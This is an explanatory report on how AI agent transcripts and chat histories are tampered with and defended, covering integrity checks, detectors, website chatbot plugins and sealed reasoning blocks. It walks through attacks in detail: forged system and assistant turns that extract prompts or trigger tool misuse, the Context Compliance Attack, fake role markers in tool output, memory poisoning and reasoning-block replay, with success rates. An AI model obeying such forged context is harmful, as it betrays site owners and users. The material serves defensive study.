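# Protecting an AI agent's transcript: cryptographic integrity checks and learned detection of tampering

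## How an agent's transcript is built and who can change it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. At each step, the model produces a reply, the program acts on it (runs a search, edits a file, sends a message), and the result goes back to the model. Each reply depends on the model's *context*, which is all the text it receives for that reply. The program rebuilds the context every time from a stored record, the *transcript*, and often also from memories saved from earlier sessions. Anyone who can edit the transcript or the memories can steer the agent without changing the model.

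Engineers and researchers protect an agent's transcript in two main ways. Cryptographic integrity checks attach a short code to each piece of the transcript when it is created, so that later changes are detectable. Learned detection uses a trained model to judge whether a transcript looks manipulated. How well either works depends a good deal on who can write to the transcript and when.

### Why the history goes back every time

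A language model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, describes each text-generation request to its programming interface (API) as "independent and stateless". Claude models work the same way by default. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. Users experience a continuous conversation because ordinary software around the model saves the earlier turns and includes them in each new request. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) conclude that the history is a security concern because it is infrastructure rather than a property of the model, so people can modify it.

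Providers can also hold the history on their own servers instead of leaving it with the developer. A developer using OpenAI's API can pass an identifier for the previous response rather than the whole conversation, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta. The model still processes the old text on every call, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input either way.

### One run in three requests

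The example here is an agent with one tool, a weather lookup. The first two requests below follow the worked example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, and the third is a follow-up added for this report. The *agent scaffold* is the software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the memory.

1. The scaffold sends a description of the tool and one message, the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The model cannot look anything up, so its reply is a structured block with the tool's name, the location and an identifier for the call.
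2. The scaffold runs the lookup and gets 15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy. It sends a new request with three messages: the question, the model's tool call, and the result, which carries the call's identifier. The model now answers in words.
3. The user asks whether to take a coat. The third request holds five messages: the four that already exist (question, tool call, result, answer) and the new question.

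When the model answers the coat question, its only record of the lookup is the text in messages three and four. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude never receives a tool's code, only its description and the result the application returns. If somebody changes the 15 in message three to 35 before the third request is sent, the model has no independent memory to check it against. The model's earlier answer in message four still gives the old figure, so a careful reader might notice the mismatch, unless the same person edits that message too.

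Between requests the transcript has to sit somewhere. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, writes each session to a file on the local disk: the prompt, every tool call, every result, every response. A developer can copy that file to another machine and resume the session there, or have the library mirror the entries to a database, as Anthropic sets out in its guide to session storage. That guide has some details that matter to anyone who wants to check the record for tampering:

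- The database must return entries with the same content, but the bytes may differ. Some databases reorder the fields inside an entry, and the library accepts that.
- After *compaction*, when a summary replaces older turns so that a long conversation still fits, a session with 503 stored entries may come back as 18 messages.
- Copying a session to branch off in another direction rewrites its session and message identifiers.
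- If a write to the outside database keeps failing, the library drops that batch of entries, logs an error and carries on.

None of this is an attack. A check that treated every difference as one would raise alarms all day.

### Roles, and the single sequence underneath

Every message has a role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* lists the usual ones: *system* for directives on how the model should act, *user* for the user's messages and *assistant* for the model's output. Providers label tool results differently. Anthropic's API puts them inside a *user* message, while OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has a separate *tool* role.

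The API represents messages as a list with separate fields, but the model receives them as one long sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A template converts the list into this sequence, adding control tokens to mark where each message starts and whose it is. These markers differ between models, even between two chat models built from the same base model. To get a reply, the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

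The software adds the assistant label, so the label is not evidence that the model wrote the text that follows it. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves. There are legitimate reasons to do this, such as giving the model a sample exchange to imitate.

The labels also indicate which instructions take priority when they conflict. The guide to the gpt-oss format, in the Chinese translation *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. False role markers can also influence models. Giovanny and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, in which false role markers inside a tool's output raised the success rate of attacks from about 5% to 32%.

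### Where the record can change

| Place | What somebody can alter there | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Client (browser or app) | The whole history, if the client holds it | The end user |
| Network request | Any message or role label in the request | Whoever sends the request |
| Agent scaffold | Everything in the context | The developer or operator |
| Transcript file or database | Earlier turns and tool results | The operator, and anyone with access to the disk or the database account |
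| Memory store | Entries that later sessions will read | The operator, the agent itself, and other agents with write permission |
| Tool output | Text that is about to enter the context | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever wrote the pages or documents it fetches |

The first two rows usually describe the same person. Encrypting the connection prevents strangers from tampering with a request, but not the user who composes it. According to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, most providers rely on the client to send the history because this design scales well. The client can be a company's server, in which case the end user never handles the history. It can also be a visitor's browser. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) found chatbot plugins on 8,000 websites that take the history from the browser without verifying it.

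Tool output is the hardest part of the transcript to attribute to anyone. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) sorts an agent's sources into three tiers. User prompts and entries the user explicitly authorised are trusted, the results of audited or sandboxed tools are semi-trusted, and web pages and other outside documents are external. Cryptography can establish that a semi-trusted result came from the named tool, but an attacker may still have shaped its content if the tool reads material the attacker controls. A web search that runs on the provider's own servers has the same problem, because strangers wrote the pages.

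The protections generally assume that the scaffold is honest, unlike the other parties that can change the transcript. Ouyang and Hou's design keeps the signing keys in the host process that runs the agent and assumes that no attacker can modify that process. Giovanny and colleagues likewise assume that the orchestrator, which stores the digests or signs the changes, is not malicious. The components that must be honest for a protection to work are its *trusted base*. A scheme with the scaffold in its trusted base does not protect against a dishonest operator, so it is a reasonable choice for a company guarding its own agent but a poor one for a model provider worried about tampering by its customers.

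Three attacks on the record have names of their own, and they differ in where the text enters.

A *prefill* is the start of a model's reply that somebody other than the model writes at the very end of the context. The model then continues it. In Anthropic's API, an assistant message is a prefill only if it comes last in the request, and Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject prefills. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can prefill its replies freely.

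In *history injection*, the attacker adds, changes or removes earlier turns, so the model acts on a conversation that did not happen. The attacker needs write access to wherever the history is held, which may be the client, the request, the scaffold or the database.

*Memory poisoning* corrupts the store that an agent consults in later sessions, and the attacker may not need write access to it. An agent can read a hostile web page, save a note about it through its normal routine, and retrieve the note weeks later in an unrelated session. Ouyang and Hou treat one variant as the hard case for a defence, in which the agent stores its own summary of what it read instead of the hostile text. That summary is an authentic entry by the agent in every technical sense.

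### Digests, tags and signatures

The cryptographic checks use a few standard tools, and the weather agent is enough to show what each one proves.

A *digest* is the output of a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards agency, compares it to a fingerprint that depends on the entire contents. In the simplest use, described by Giovanny and colleagues, the software computes the digest of the stored history after each turn, then computes it again before the next turn and compares the two. If the 15 has become 35, the digests differ. The hash function has to be *collision-resistant*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same digest. The comparison then detects any change to the bytes, and an unchanged history never triggers a false alarm.

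Computing a digest requires no secret, so anyone who can edit the transcript and overwrite the stored digest can compute a new one that matches. The digest therefore has to be stored where the attacker cannot write. The check also compares exact bytes, so it would fail if a database reordered the fields. To prevent this, software has to put the record into one fixed form before hashing or signing it, as Ouyang and Hou do with a standard encoding that sets the order of the fields.

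A *message authentication code* (MAC) adds a secret key. The software computes a tag from the text and the key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for altered text. Checking a tag means recomputing it and comparing the two, so the checker also needs the key, as LibreTexts points out. Anyone who can check a tag can therefore also make one. A MAC suits a provider or scaffold that verifies its own records, but it cannot settle a dispute between two parties who share the key. According to NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)*, a MAC provides authenticity and integrity but not *non-repudiation*, the property that a signer cannot later deny having signed.

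A *digital signature* is made with a private key and checked with a matching public key, so an outside auditor can verify the weather result without being able to forge one. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, signatures provide authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation. Signing does not hide the content.

All of these still allow *replay*. If somebody copies yesterday's genuine weather result and its tag into today's transcript, the tag is still valid because the text hasn't changed. NIST's glossary entry *replay attack* describes the general form, in which an attacker captures a legitimate message and sends it again later. The usual guard is to compute the tag over the text together with other data, such as the session's identifier, the message's position and a *nonce*, a value that NIST defines as never repeated with the same key. If each message has its own separate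 tag, an attacker can also delete a message and leave the remaining tags valid. A hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it, exposes a missing entry in the middle.

Giovanny and colleagues state as a lemma that integrity does not guarantee truth, and this limits even a perfect scheme. If the weather service reports the wrong temperature, the software still stores and signs it correctly. Likewise, the poisoned summary in the agent's memory has a valid signature because the agent's key signed it, but the signature contains no information about which web page the summary came from.

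### Detectors and how to score them

Learned detection looks for signs of tampering in the transcript's content. The detector may be a language model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict, or a small classifier that reads the *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the text. It needs no cryptographic keys and no cooperation from whoever stored the record. It sometimes misses tampering and sometimes flags transcripts that nobody changed, and a single figure may not show both kinds of error.

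The *false-positive rate* is the share of untouched transcripts that a check flags as tampered. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of tampered items that the check catches and the share of untouched items that it passes. A detector that catches 80 of 100 tampered transcripts and passes 90 of 100 untouched ones has a false-positive rate of 10% and a balanced accuracy of 85%. Researchers prefer balanced accuracy to plain accuracy because a detector that never flags anything scores only 50%, the same as guessing. If one transcript in a thousand were tampered, that detector's plain accuracy would be 99.9%.

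Because tampering is rare, false positives can far outnumber real detections. If the 85% detector checks 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which are tampered, it catches 8 of them and also flags 999 untampered ones, a false positive rate of 10%. The rate was much higher in Giovanny and colleagues' tests, where classic defences that look for suspicious patterns flagged between 35% and 50% of benign sessions.

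A cryptographic check establishes whether the bytes are the ones the software recorded, and a detector judges whether the content looks manipulated. Each can catch a problem that the other misses. If someone changes 15 degrees to 17 throughout the weather transcript, a digest stored in a safe place exposes the change, but a detector has almost no evidence of it because 17 is a plausible temperature and all the messages agree. If the weather service itself returns a line of hostile instructions along with the forecast, the scaffold records that line accurately and every digest matches, so only a judgement about what the text says could catch it.

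## Chatbots that accept whatever history the browser sends

When a visitor types a question into a shop website's chatbot, the browser often sends the earlier conversation along with it, including the chatbot's replies. *When AI Meets the Web*, by Yigitcan Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, measures how often that history goes unchecked and what a visitor gains by rewriting it.

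Small sites usually install a chatbot plugin, a ready-made add-on that connects the page to a commercial model, rather than build their own chatbot. Kaya and colleagues chose 17 plugins. Seven came from the marketplace of WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites. A search there returned 116 candidates, and the team dropped those that had fewer than 50 installations, those that did not use a language model for chat, and those it could not run or customise on its own machine. The other ten were commercial products that work on any site.

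Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code. The team looked for these markers in the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38.3 million domains, and found them on 10,417 sites. The study's site counts are counts of installations, and not every installed chatbot works. In a hand check of 200 sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

### Eight plugins without a check

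Three of the 17 plugins hold a connection open for the whole conversation, and the connection keeps the history. The other 14 use ordinary web requests, which are independent of one another, so they have to store the history somewhere between messages. Some store it on a server, some use the model provider's storage feature, and eight leave it in the browser, which sends back part or all of it with every message.

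None of those eight verifies that the history the browser sends back matches what the chatbot and the visitor wrote. Seven accept forged messages in both the *assistant* and *system* roles, and one accepts only forged *assistant* messages. The system role matters more because it carries the site owner's instructions. A forged system message appears in the context alongside the real ones, and the model cannot distinguish between them.

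As a defence, model providers train models to follow a ranking of roles, known as the *instruction hierarchy*. Forged role labels defeat this defence because the training assumes that the labels are right. Kaya and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes a single label from *user* to *system* puts the model in a situation its training did not cover.

A site owner would struggle to notice the tampering, because the affected plugins' dashboards left out all system messages, forged or real, and still showed the chatbot's original greeting even when an attacker had overwritten it.

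### How much a forged role helps

The team first tested this on 300 randomly chosen live sites that ran the most popular plugin. They tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the owner's standing instructions, which models normally withhold. A plain request from the user worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. The leaks did little damage, since 76% of the prompts were minor variations on the plugin company's templates and contained nothing sensitive. But they showed how much control over the model the forgery gave.

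For a controlled comparison, the researchers built their own version of a typical chatbot, a sales agent for water bottles, and tested it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attacker tried to make it reveal its prompt, write code (which gives the attacker free use of a model the site owner pays for), or misuse a notification tool to post a malicious link to everyone in the company. The figures below are for the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accept extra system messages mid-conversation, and come from tests in which the owner's instructions told the model to refuse unrelated tasks.

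| Attacker's goal | Ordinary user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Write code | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Misuse the notification tool | 0% | 34% | 40% |

Kaya and colleagues estimate that forging makes attacks three to eight times as effective overall, but the effect varied widely between models. Google's Gemini models misused the tool in nearly every run when an ordinary user message asked them to, so forging added nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 never revealed its prompt or wrote code, whichever role the attacker used, but it misused the tool in every run with a forged assistant message and in none with a user message. Stricter instructions from the owner made the coding attack much less successful but did not help against the tool attack. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well behave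 differently.

### What the vendors did

The researchers told all eight plugin makers about the vulnerability in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The largest, whose plugin ran on about half of the 8,000 affected sites, had moved its message handling to its own servers by December. The second largest acknowledged the problem but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". Its plugin stayed vulnerable, though it now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six did not answer or had not acted by the time of the paper.

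The number of sites using the seven plugins that stayed vulnerable grew from about 3,800 in August 2024 to about 5,700 by April 2025, because plugin chatbots were spreading quickly. One of the seven also contacted the model provider directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site owner's API key. Anyone with that key can send the model any history they like without going through the plugin.

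### Microsoft's warning of March 2025

Before the plugin study came out, Microsoft had published a more general version of the problem, which Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem called the *Context Compliance Attack*. The attacker supplies a history in which the assistant has already started on a forbidden subject and offered to continue, then sends a message accepting the offer. Many models comply. The user is working against the model provider's safety training, whereas the visitor in the plugin study works against the site owner's instructions.

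Russinovich and Salem tried 11 tasks, which ranged from a rant full of swearing to instructions for a pipe bomb. They made up to five attempts per task with each model, counted a task as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand. Of the 18 models in the paper, only the two Llama 2 models did not comply with any task. Both Llama 3.1 models complied with all 11 tasks and OpenAI's o1 with six. Most successes came on the first attempt.

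The test is weaker evidence than the plugin study because it has no control condition. Microsoft did not report how often the models would have complied with the same requests without a forged history, and some might have written a fight scene or a profane rant anyway. The attack often works, but it is unclear how much of its success is due to the forgery.

According to Microsoft, systems that keep the conversation on their own servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, are not susceptible. It reports no trials on them, but the conclusion follows from the design, because users can't edit the earlier turns. GPT-4o complied with most of the tasks through the API and was also one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, so the weakness was in letting the user's side hold the conversation history.

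### Storing the history or signing it

Microsoft proposed two fixes, and Kaya and colleagues recommend very similar ones to plugin makers. Either the server keeps the history and ignores any version the client sends, or the client keeps it and the server signs it.

To sign the history, the server would use a secret key to compute a tag over the conversation so far, and send the tag to the browser with each reply. The browser would return the history and the tag with the next message. The server would then recompute the tag and refuse the request if the two tags differed. Both sources refer to signatures, but a message authentication code would be enough, since the server both creates and checks the tag.

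| | History on the server | Signed history on the client |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The model provider, the plugin company or the site | The client |
| Who holds a key | Nobody needs a signing key, but the server must control who can open and change each conversation | The server that makes and checks the tags |
| Work for the server | Storing every conversation and finding it again | Checking and making a tag on each request |
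| Privacy | The server accumulates conversations | The server can forget the text after each reply |
| Old versions | The server knows which turn is the latest | The client can send back an earlier version whose tag is still valid |

The last row is the replay problem. A visitor who dislikes where a conversation has gone can send back a copy from three turns ago, and its tag will still be valid. To prevent that, the server has to store at least the latest tag for each conversation, which is much smaller than the text.

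Microsoft considers signing the more scalable choice, because keeping every user's chats is expensive. OpenAI evidently finds the cost acceptable, since it stores responses by default. A developer can pass the identifier of the previous response or use a *conversation object*, a stored record with its own identifier that can continue across sessions and devices. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, but it keeps conversation objects until somebody deletes them.

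Privacy is a harder obstacle than cost. Some customers have a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI's data-control rules force the storage setting off for these customers, even if a request sets it to on. Conversation objects are not eligible for the agreement and may keep content even when the customer has it enabled. A bank or hospital that insists on zero retention therefore has to hold the history itself and send it each time, the arrangement Microsoft warned about. Signing suits such a customer much better, because the provider needs to keep only a key. OpenAI already has the client carry one part of the record, the model's reasoning, in encrypted form.

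OpenAI is also developing storage that keeps customers' content on its own machines, encrypted with keys the customers control. This is meant to let automated systems look for misuse across several conversations without staff reading them. The design shows that a party can store a conversation without being able to read it, but it doesn't protect the history from forgery.

Neither remedy automatically protects a provider from its own customers. OpenAI's reference for conversation objects shows a developer creating one with a message already in it, so whoever holds the API key can still write to the server's record. This is fine for a shop worried about its visitors, because only the shop holds the key. A model provider worried about developers would also have to refuse any assistant message it had not produced itself. That would break honest uses, such as the sample exchanges that Anthropic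 lets developers write and the workflows that the second-largest plugin's developers wanted to keep.

With open-weight models, there is no provider to store or sign the history. Microsoft suggests that the model itself would need changes to reject a history with an invalid signature. Someone who has the weights could presumably remove that check.

### Turns written inside a genuine message

Even if the server stores the whole conversation and nobody can alter it, a visitor can type a message that looks like several turns of chat, with invented replies from the assistant. The server accurately records this as one user message, but the model receives everything as a single stream of text and may process the message as a conversation that took place. Every integrity check still passes. Giovanny and colleagues treat this limit formally in a theorem about coverage.

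Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this on the models of the time. Their attacker had no access to the API and could only type in the message box. The test put a real conversation in the history and an invented one inside the next user message, then asked the model to repeat its last reply. The forgery worked if the model repeated the invented reply. With the best layouts for the invented turns that an automated search found, the forgery worked in 98% of cases for GPT-3.5, 92% for Llama 3 8B and 82% for InternLM-7B, the most resistant of the eight models. These rates exclude examples that a model could not answer even when the same exchange was in its real history.

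The invented turns worked about as well with layouts from the search as with the model's real markers, and those layouts got past OpenAI's filter for its reserved markers. Wei and colleagues reported success rates of up to 98% at drawing out forbidden answers. That figure is probably too high, because they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

Outsiders can also attack an agent through the results of its tools. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) assumed an attacker who controls one tool result but knows neither the user's request nor the agent's instructions. They compared a plain hostile instruction with the same instruction wrapped in forged role markers that made it look like a message from the system or the user. On AgentDojo, the plain instruction succeeded in 5.18% of cases on average over six open-weight models, and the version with forged markers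 in 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a simpler test of whether the agent calls the attacker's tool, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. When the tool result contained an invented conversation leading up to the attacker's instruction, the InjecAgent figure reached 52.33%.

Attack success varied widely around these averages. On AgentDojo, it rose from 0.3% to 51.4% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% against Llama 4. Chang and colleagues did not know the real markers of closed models, so they borrowed markers from open ones. The best match raised success against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, but success against Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. Adding warnings to the prompt did not help. Two commercial-style detectors reduced attack success, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged anything, so the agent often failed at its real task.

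A simple filter that removed markers from tool results missed slightly altered ones, which still worked. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that changes how the server encodes markers. A real marker normally reaches the model as a single reserved token, but the server's software can also encode the same characters as several ordinary word fragments. Encoding forged markers as ordinary fragments reduced attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it fell by only 8 points, because the model still treated the forged text as a real turn based on its wording.

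Both encodings correspond to exactly the same text, so anyone who signs transcripts can't distinguish them by reading the log or comparing digests of the text, although the model may behave very differently. The usual software setting for encoding markers as ordinary text can also miss some of them. Zhan and colleagues found that it missed the markers around tool output for 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face.

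Fake user messages can still fool newer closed models. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models carried out a hostile task when the real user requested it and when the request came from a fake user message inside a tool result. This comparison separates models that mistake the speaker from those that would refuse the task anyway. GPT-5.4 complied 49.8% of the time with the real user and 47.8% with the fake one. Claude Opus 5 barely distinguished between them, complying 28.6% and 29.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The attacker in the experiment could insert any characters, and a tool that cleans its output would make the attack harder.

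As for why this happens, Edelman and colleagues found that models guess the speaker partly from the formatting around a message and partly from its style and content. A short request looks like a user message, and a block of structured data looks like tool output. During training, these clues nearly always agree with the real labels, so a model can do well without learning to rely on the labels alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) is consistent with this. Across its 626 attempts with forged reasoning, the attack succeeded more often the more strongly the model's internal state represented the text as the model's own thinking.

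Website chatbots face the same risk from text that their own software collects. Fifteen of the 17 plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* can copy text from the site into the chatbot's context, including customers' reviews and the shop's own pages. The team examined 100 online shops, and 13 had chatbots that could repeat details from reviews. Seven plugins insert the copied text as a system message, which gives a stranger's review the same standing as the owner's instructions. In the team's tests, labelling the copied text as a tool result was safest, and the other placements let through up to five times as many attacks. Kaya and colleagues reported the problem to the two largest plugin makers, including the one that had moved its history to the server, but neither had taken steps to fix it.

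## Sealed reasoning blocks in the Claude, OpenAI and Gemini APIs

One of Microsoft's two remedies for forged histories is to have the client keep the conversation and the server authenticate it. This already exists for one part of the transcript, the model's reasoning. Current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reason at length before they answer. The companies return this reasoning to the developer in an encrypted block, which the developer's software stores and sends back but cannot read. The block is also meant to be *tamper-evident*, so that the provider's server detects any change to it.

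### Why the client carries text it cannot read

When a model calls a weather tool, it has usually already reasoned about why it needs the forecast and how to use it. It then stops until the result arrives in a new request. If its earlier reasoning isn't included in the context again, the model has to redo it. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the sealed reasoning block as a "save state" from which the model resumes.

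The providers seal the reasoning to keep it private; otherwise, plain text would work as well. Developers who use Claude get a summary at most, and Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw text. One worry is *distillation*, in which somebody trains another model on the first one's output.

Providers could also keep the reasoning private by storing it on their own servers, but customers with zero data retention and developers who manage their own history keep the transcript themselves. Encryption lets the provider include hidden reasoning in that transcript, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default when storage is off or the customer has zero data retention.

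Even when a transcript travels through the client, the provider may keep a copy. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and Claude Mythos 5.2, a version for verified organisations. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* allows exceptions only with the company's express authorisation.

The standard way to seal a block is *authenticated encryption*, which hides the text and makes changes to it detectable. Green inferred that OpenAI and Anthropic both use it, because the sealed text looks random, grows with the amount of reasoning, and causes an error if altered. The provider both makes and checks the blocks, so it needs only secret keys, and nobody else can read, make or verify a block. Anthropic calls the sealed field a *signature*, but when Green tested it, he found no digital signature for an outside auditor to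 check.

### The round trip of a block

With a Claude model that reasons before it acts, the weather agent's first two requests go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the user's question and the description of the weather tool. The model reasons about the question and writes a tool call.
2. The server encrypts the full reasoning and places it in the signature field of a *thinking block*. It returns this block to the scaffold, followed by the tool call.
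3. The scaffold runs the lookup. It then sends a new request with the question, the unchanged thinking block, the tool call and the result.
4. The server checks and decrypts the signature field and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context. The model continues from there and answers the user.

A thinking block also has a readable field. Depending on the settings, it holds a different model's summary of the reasoning or is empty. Newer Claude models leave it empty by default. The field has no effect on later turns because the server rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy. If the field came back empty and a developer adds text to it, the server ignores that text.

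Anthropic requires developers to return the blocks while a tool call is in progress, because the model is still partway through one reply. For earlier turns, it recommends sending everything back, but developers may leave out the reasoning as long as they do not remove a block from between two that they keep. Some turns have no block because, in the default mode, the model decides whether a request needs reasoning and may answer a simple question directly.

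The models also differ in how long they use the reasoning. Older Claude models lose it once the user sends a new message, while recent ones keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6, which by default uses any available compatible reasoning from earlier turns. Sealed blocks therefore now take up more of the context, and Anthropic charges for them as output when the model writes the reasoning and again as input when a later request includes it.

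### What each provider checks

All three providers tell developers to return the blocks exactly as they received them. They enforce that instruction in different ways.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed item | Thinking block with a signature field | Reasoning item with encrypted content | Thought signature attached to a tool call or text |
| When to return it | Required during a tool-use turn, recommended afterwards | Needed to carry reasoning forward when OpenAI stores nothing | Required for tool calls in the current turn, recommended for text |
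| What causes an error | An altered block or, on newer models, an edit to the conversation before it | Encrypted content that fails verification | A missing signature on the first tool call in a step |
| What passes without an error | Earlier turns with no block | Reasoning from another model family, which the server leaves out | Earlier turns, text without its signature, and calls that the developer exempts |

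Google's check is the narrowest. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, the server checks only the tool calls made since the user's most recent ordinary message. The first call in each step must have its signature, or the request fails. If the model calls a weather tool for Paris and London in the same step, only the Paris call has a signature. The results of both calls are unsigned because the developer's software writes them.

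A developer can also insert tool calls that Gemini never made. Google says this might be necessary if, for example, the developer's software ran a fixed lookup without asking the model, or the conversation began with another company's model. The developer then puts a documented placeholder where the signature would go, and the server skips validation. Google strongly discourages this, and Google Cloud calls it a last resort because the model performs worse without its earlier reasoning.

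Google's signature therefore lets Gemini resume its reasoning but does not authenticate the history. A request that passes validation may still contain calls from another source. The sender can also turn validation off, so it cannot protect Google against the sender.

The other two providers authenticate only the sealed block, not the whole conversation. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to Claude on Amazon's cloud, the signature field is used to verify that Claude generated the thinking block. The signature does not cover later messages, such as a weather report two messages after the block.

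According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the three GPT-5.6 models can use one another's reasoning blocks, but GPT-5.5 cannot use theirs. When a conversation moves between model families, OpenAI leaves the incompatible reasoning out of the new model's context. In OpenAI's API reference, the item that its compaction service returns in place of older turns also has an encrypted content field.

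### Genuine blocks in the wrong conversation

After seeing an error message about a signature in a thinking block, Green spent a weekend testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs and published the results in May 2026. Changing the sealed data always caused an error. The fields inside an Anthropic block also depended on one another, so nobody could build a new block from pieces of two genuine ones.

Both APIs, however, accepted replays of unaltered blocks. They accepted an old block at a later point in the same session, in a different session, and in a session under a different account. OpenAI's API also accepted replays of blocks from a different model, while the Claude models were stricter.

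Green concluded that each provider probably used one global key for all its customers. If so, the reasoning of every zero-retention customer depended on the same secret, which the provider did not change often. The tests do not settle this, because a block could contain a reference to a separate key that the server looks up. But they indicate that the server did not reject a block for coming from the wrong account. Most replays had no visible effect, but in a few cases the answer showed that the model had read the replayed reasoning.

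One earlier report does not fit well with this. LiteLLM makes software that distributes requests among several model accounts. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes customers whose follow-up requests to OpenAI models failed in February 2026, three months before Green's post. According to the error message, the organisation identifier in the encrypted content did not match the organisation making the request. LiteLLM took this to mean that each organisation had its own key. A single global key would produce the same error if OpenAI sealed the identifier inside the block and checked it after decryption. Green's two accounts may have belonged to one organisation, or OpenAI may not have applied the check everywhere.

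Green reported the findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replay but might warn application developers in its documentation. Green thought that reasonable but still advised both companies to make blocks unusable in other sessions and accounts, even without a known way to cause harm. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that replay did have security consequences. The providers then tightened their validation so that a block verifies only in its original conversation.

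### What Anthropic now ties a block to

Anthropic calls its version *preserved thinking*. Its developer page of the same name lists three things that determine whether the model can use a returned block.

The first is the *prefix*, Anthropic's term for everything that came before the block: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and every earlier message. If any of it has changed since the model produced the block, the block fails the check. The page doesn't explain how Anthropic built the check, but a provider could get this behaviour by sealing a digest of the prefix inside the block and computing the digest again when the block returns.

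The second is the model, and the rules are mostly one-way. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 can use reasoning from the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but they cannot use its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is the only other model that can use reasoning from Fable 5.2.

The third is the account, but only for blocks from four of the models. Accounts within the same parent organisation count as linked, so they can use each other's blocks.

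| Model | Prefix check on accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Prefix check on older accounts | Block works only in its own or a linked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

A developer with an older account can opt in to the prefix check by specifying in the request how the API should handle a mismatch. The check also covers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Users of the Claude chat app or Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, don't have to do anything, because those products manage the history for them.

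If a mismatch comes from an edited prefix, the API rejects the request by default, and the error message usually shows what changed, such as the tool list or a particular message. Retrying the same request produces the same error. A developer can instead tell the API to drop the failing blocks and continue. The model then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the removed blocks.

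If a block comes from the wrong model or account, the API leaves it out without returning an error or charging for it. The stored transcript stays unchanged, so if the conversation returns to the first model, that model can use its old reasoning again. Damage to the sealed data always causes an error. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the option to drop blocks does not apply in that case.

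### Turns that carry no sealed block

In the weather agent's third request, the user asks about a coat. By then the transcript may contain two thinking blocks, one from before the tool call and one from before the model's answer. Suppose somebody has changed the 15 degrees in the tool result to 35. The first block is still valid, because nothing before it has changed. The second comes after the result, so it fails the prefix check, and the API rejects the request.

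This check protects the tool result, which has no seal of its own, but only if the second block is present. If the model answers without reasoning first, no block follows the result and the API has nothing to compare. The same happens if the second block is removed. Developers may omit the reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic's instructions for recovering from the error include removing the failing block and all later ones. The model's most recent answer is also unprotected until another block follows it, because a block covers only what came before it.

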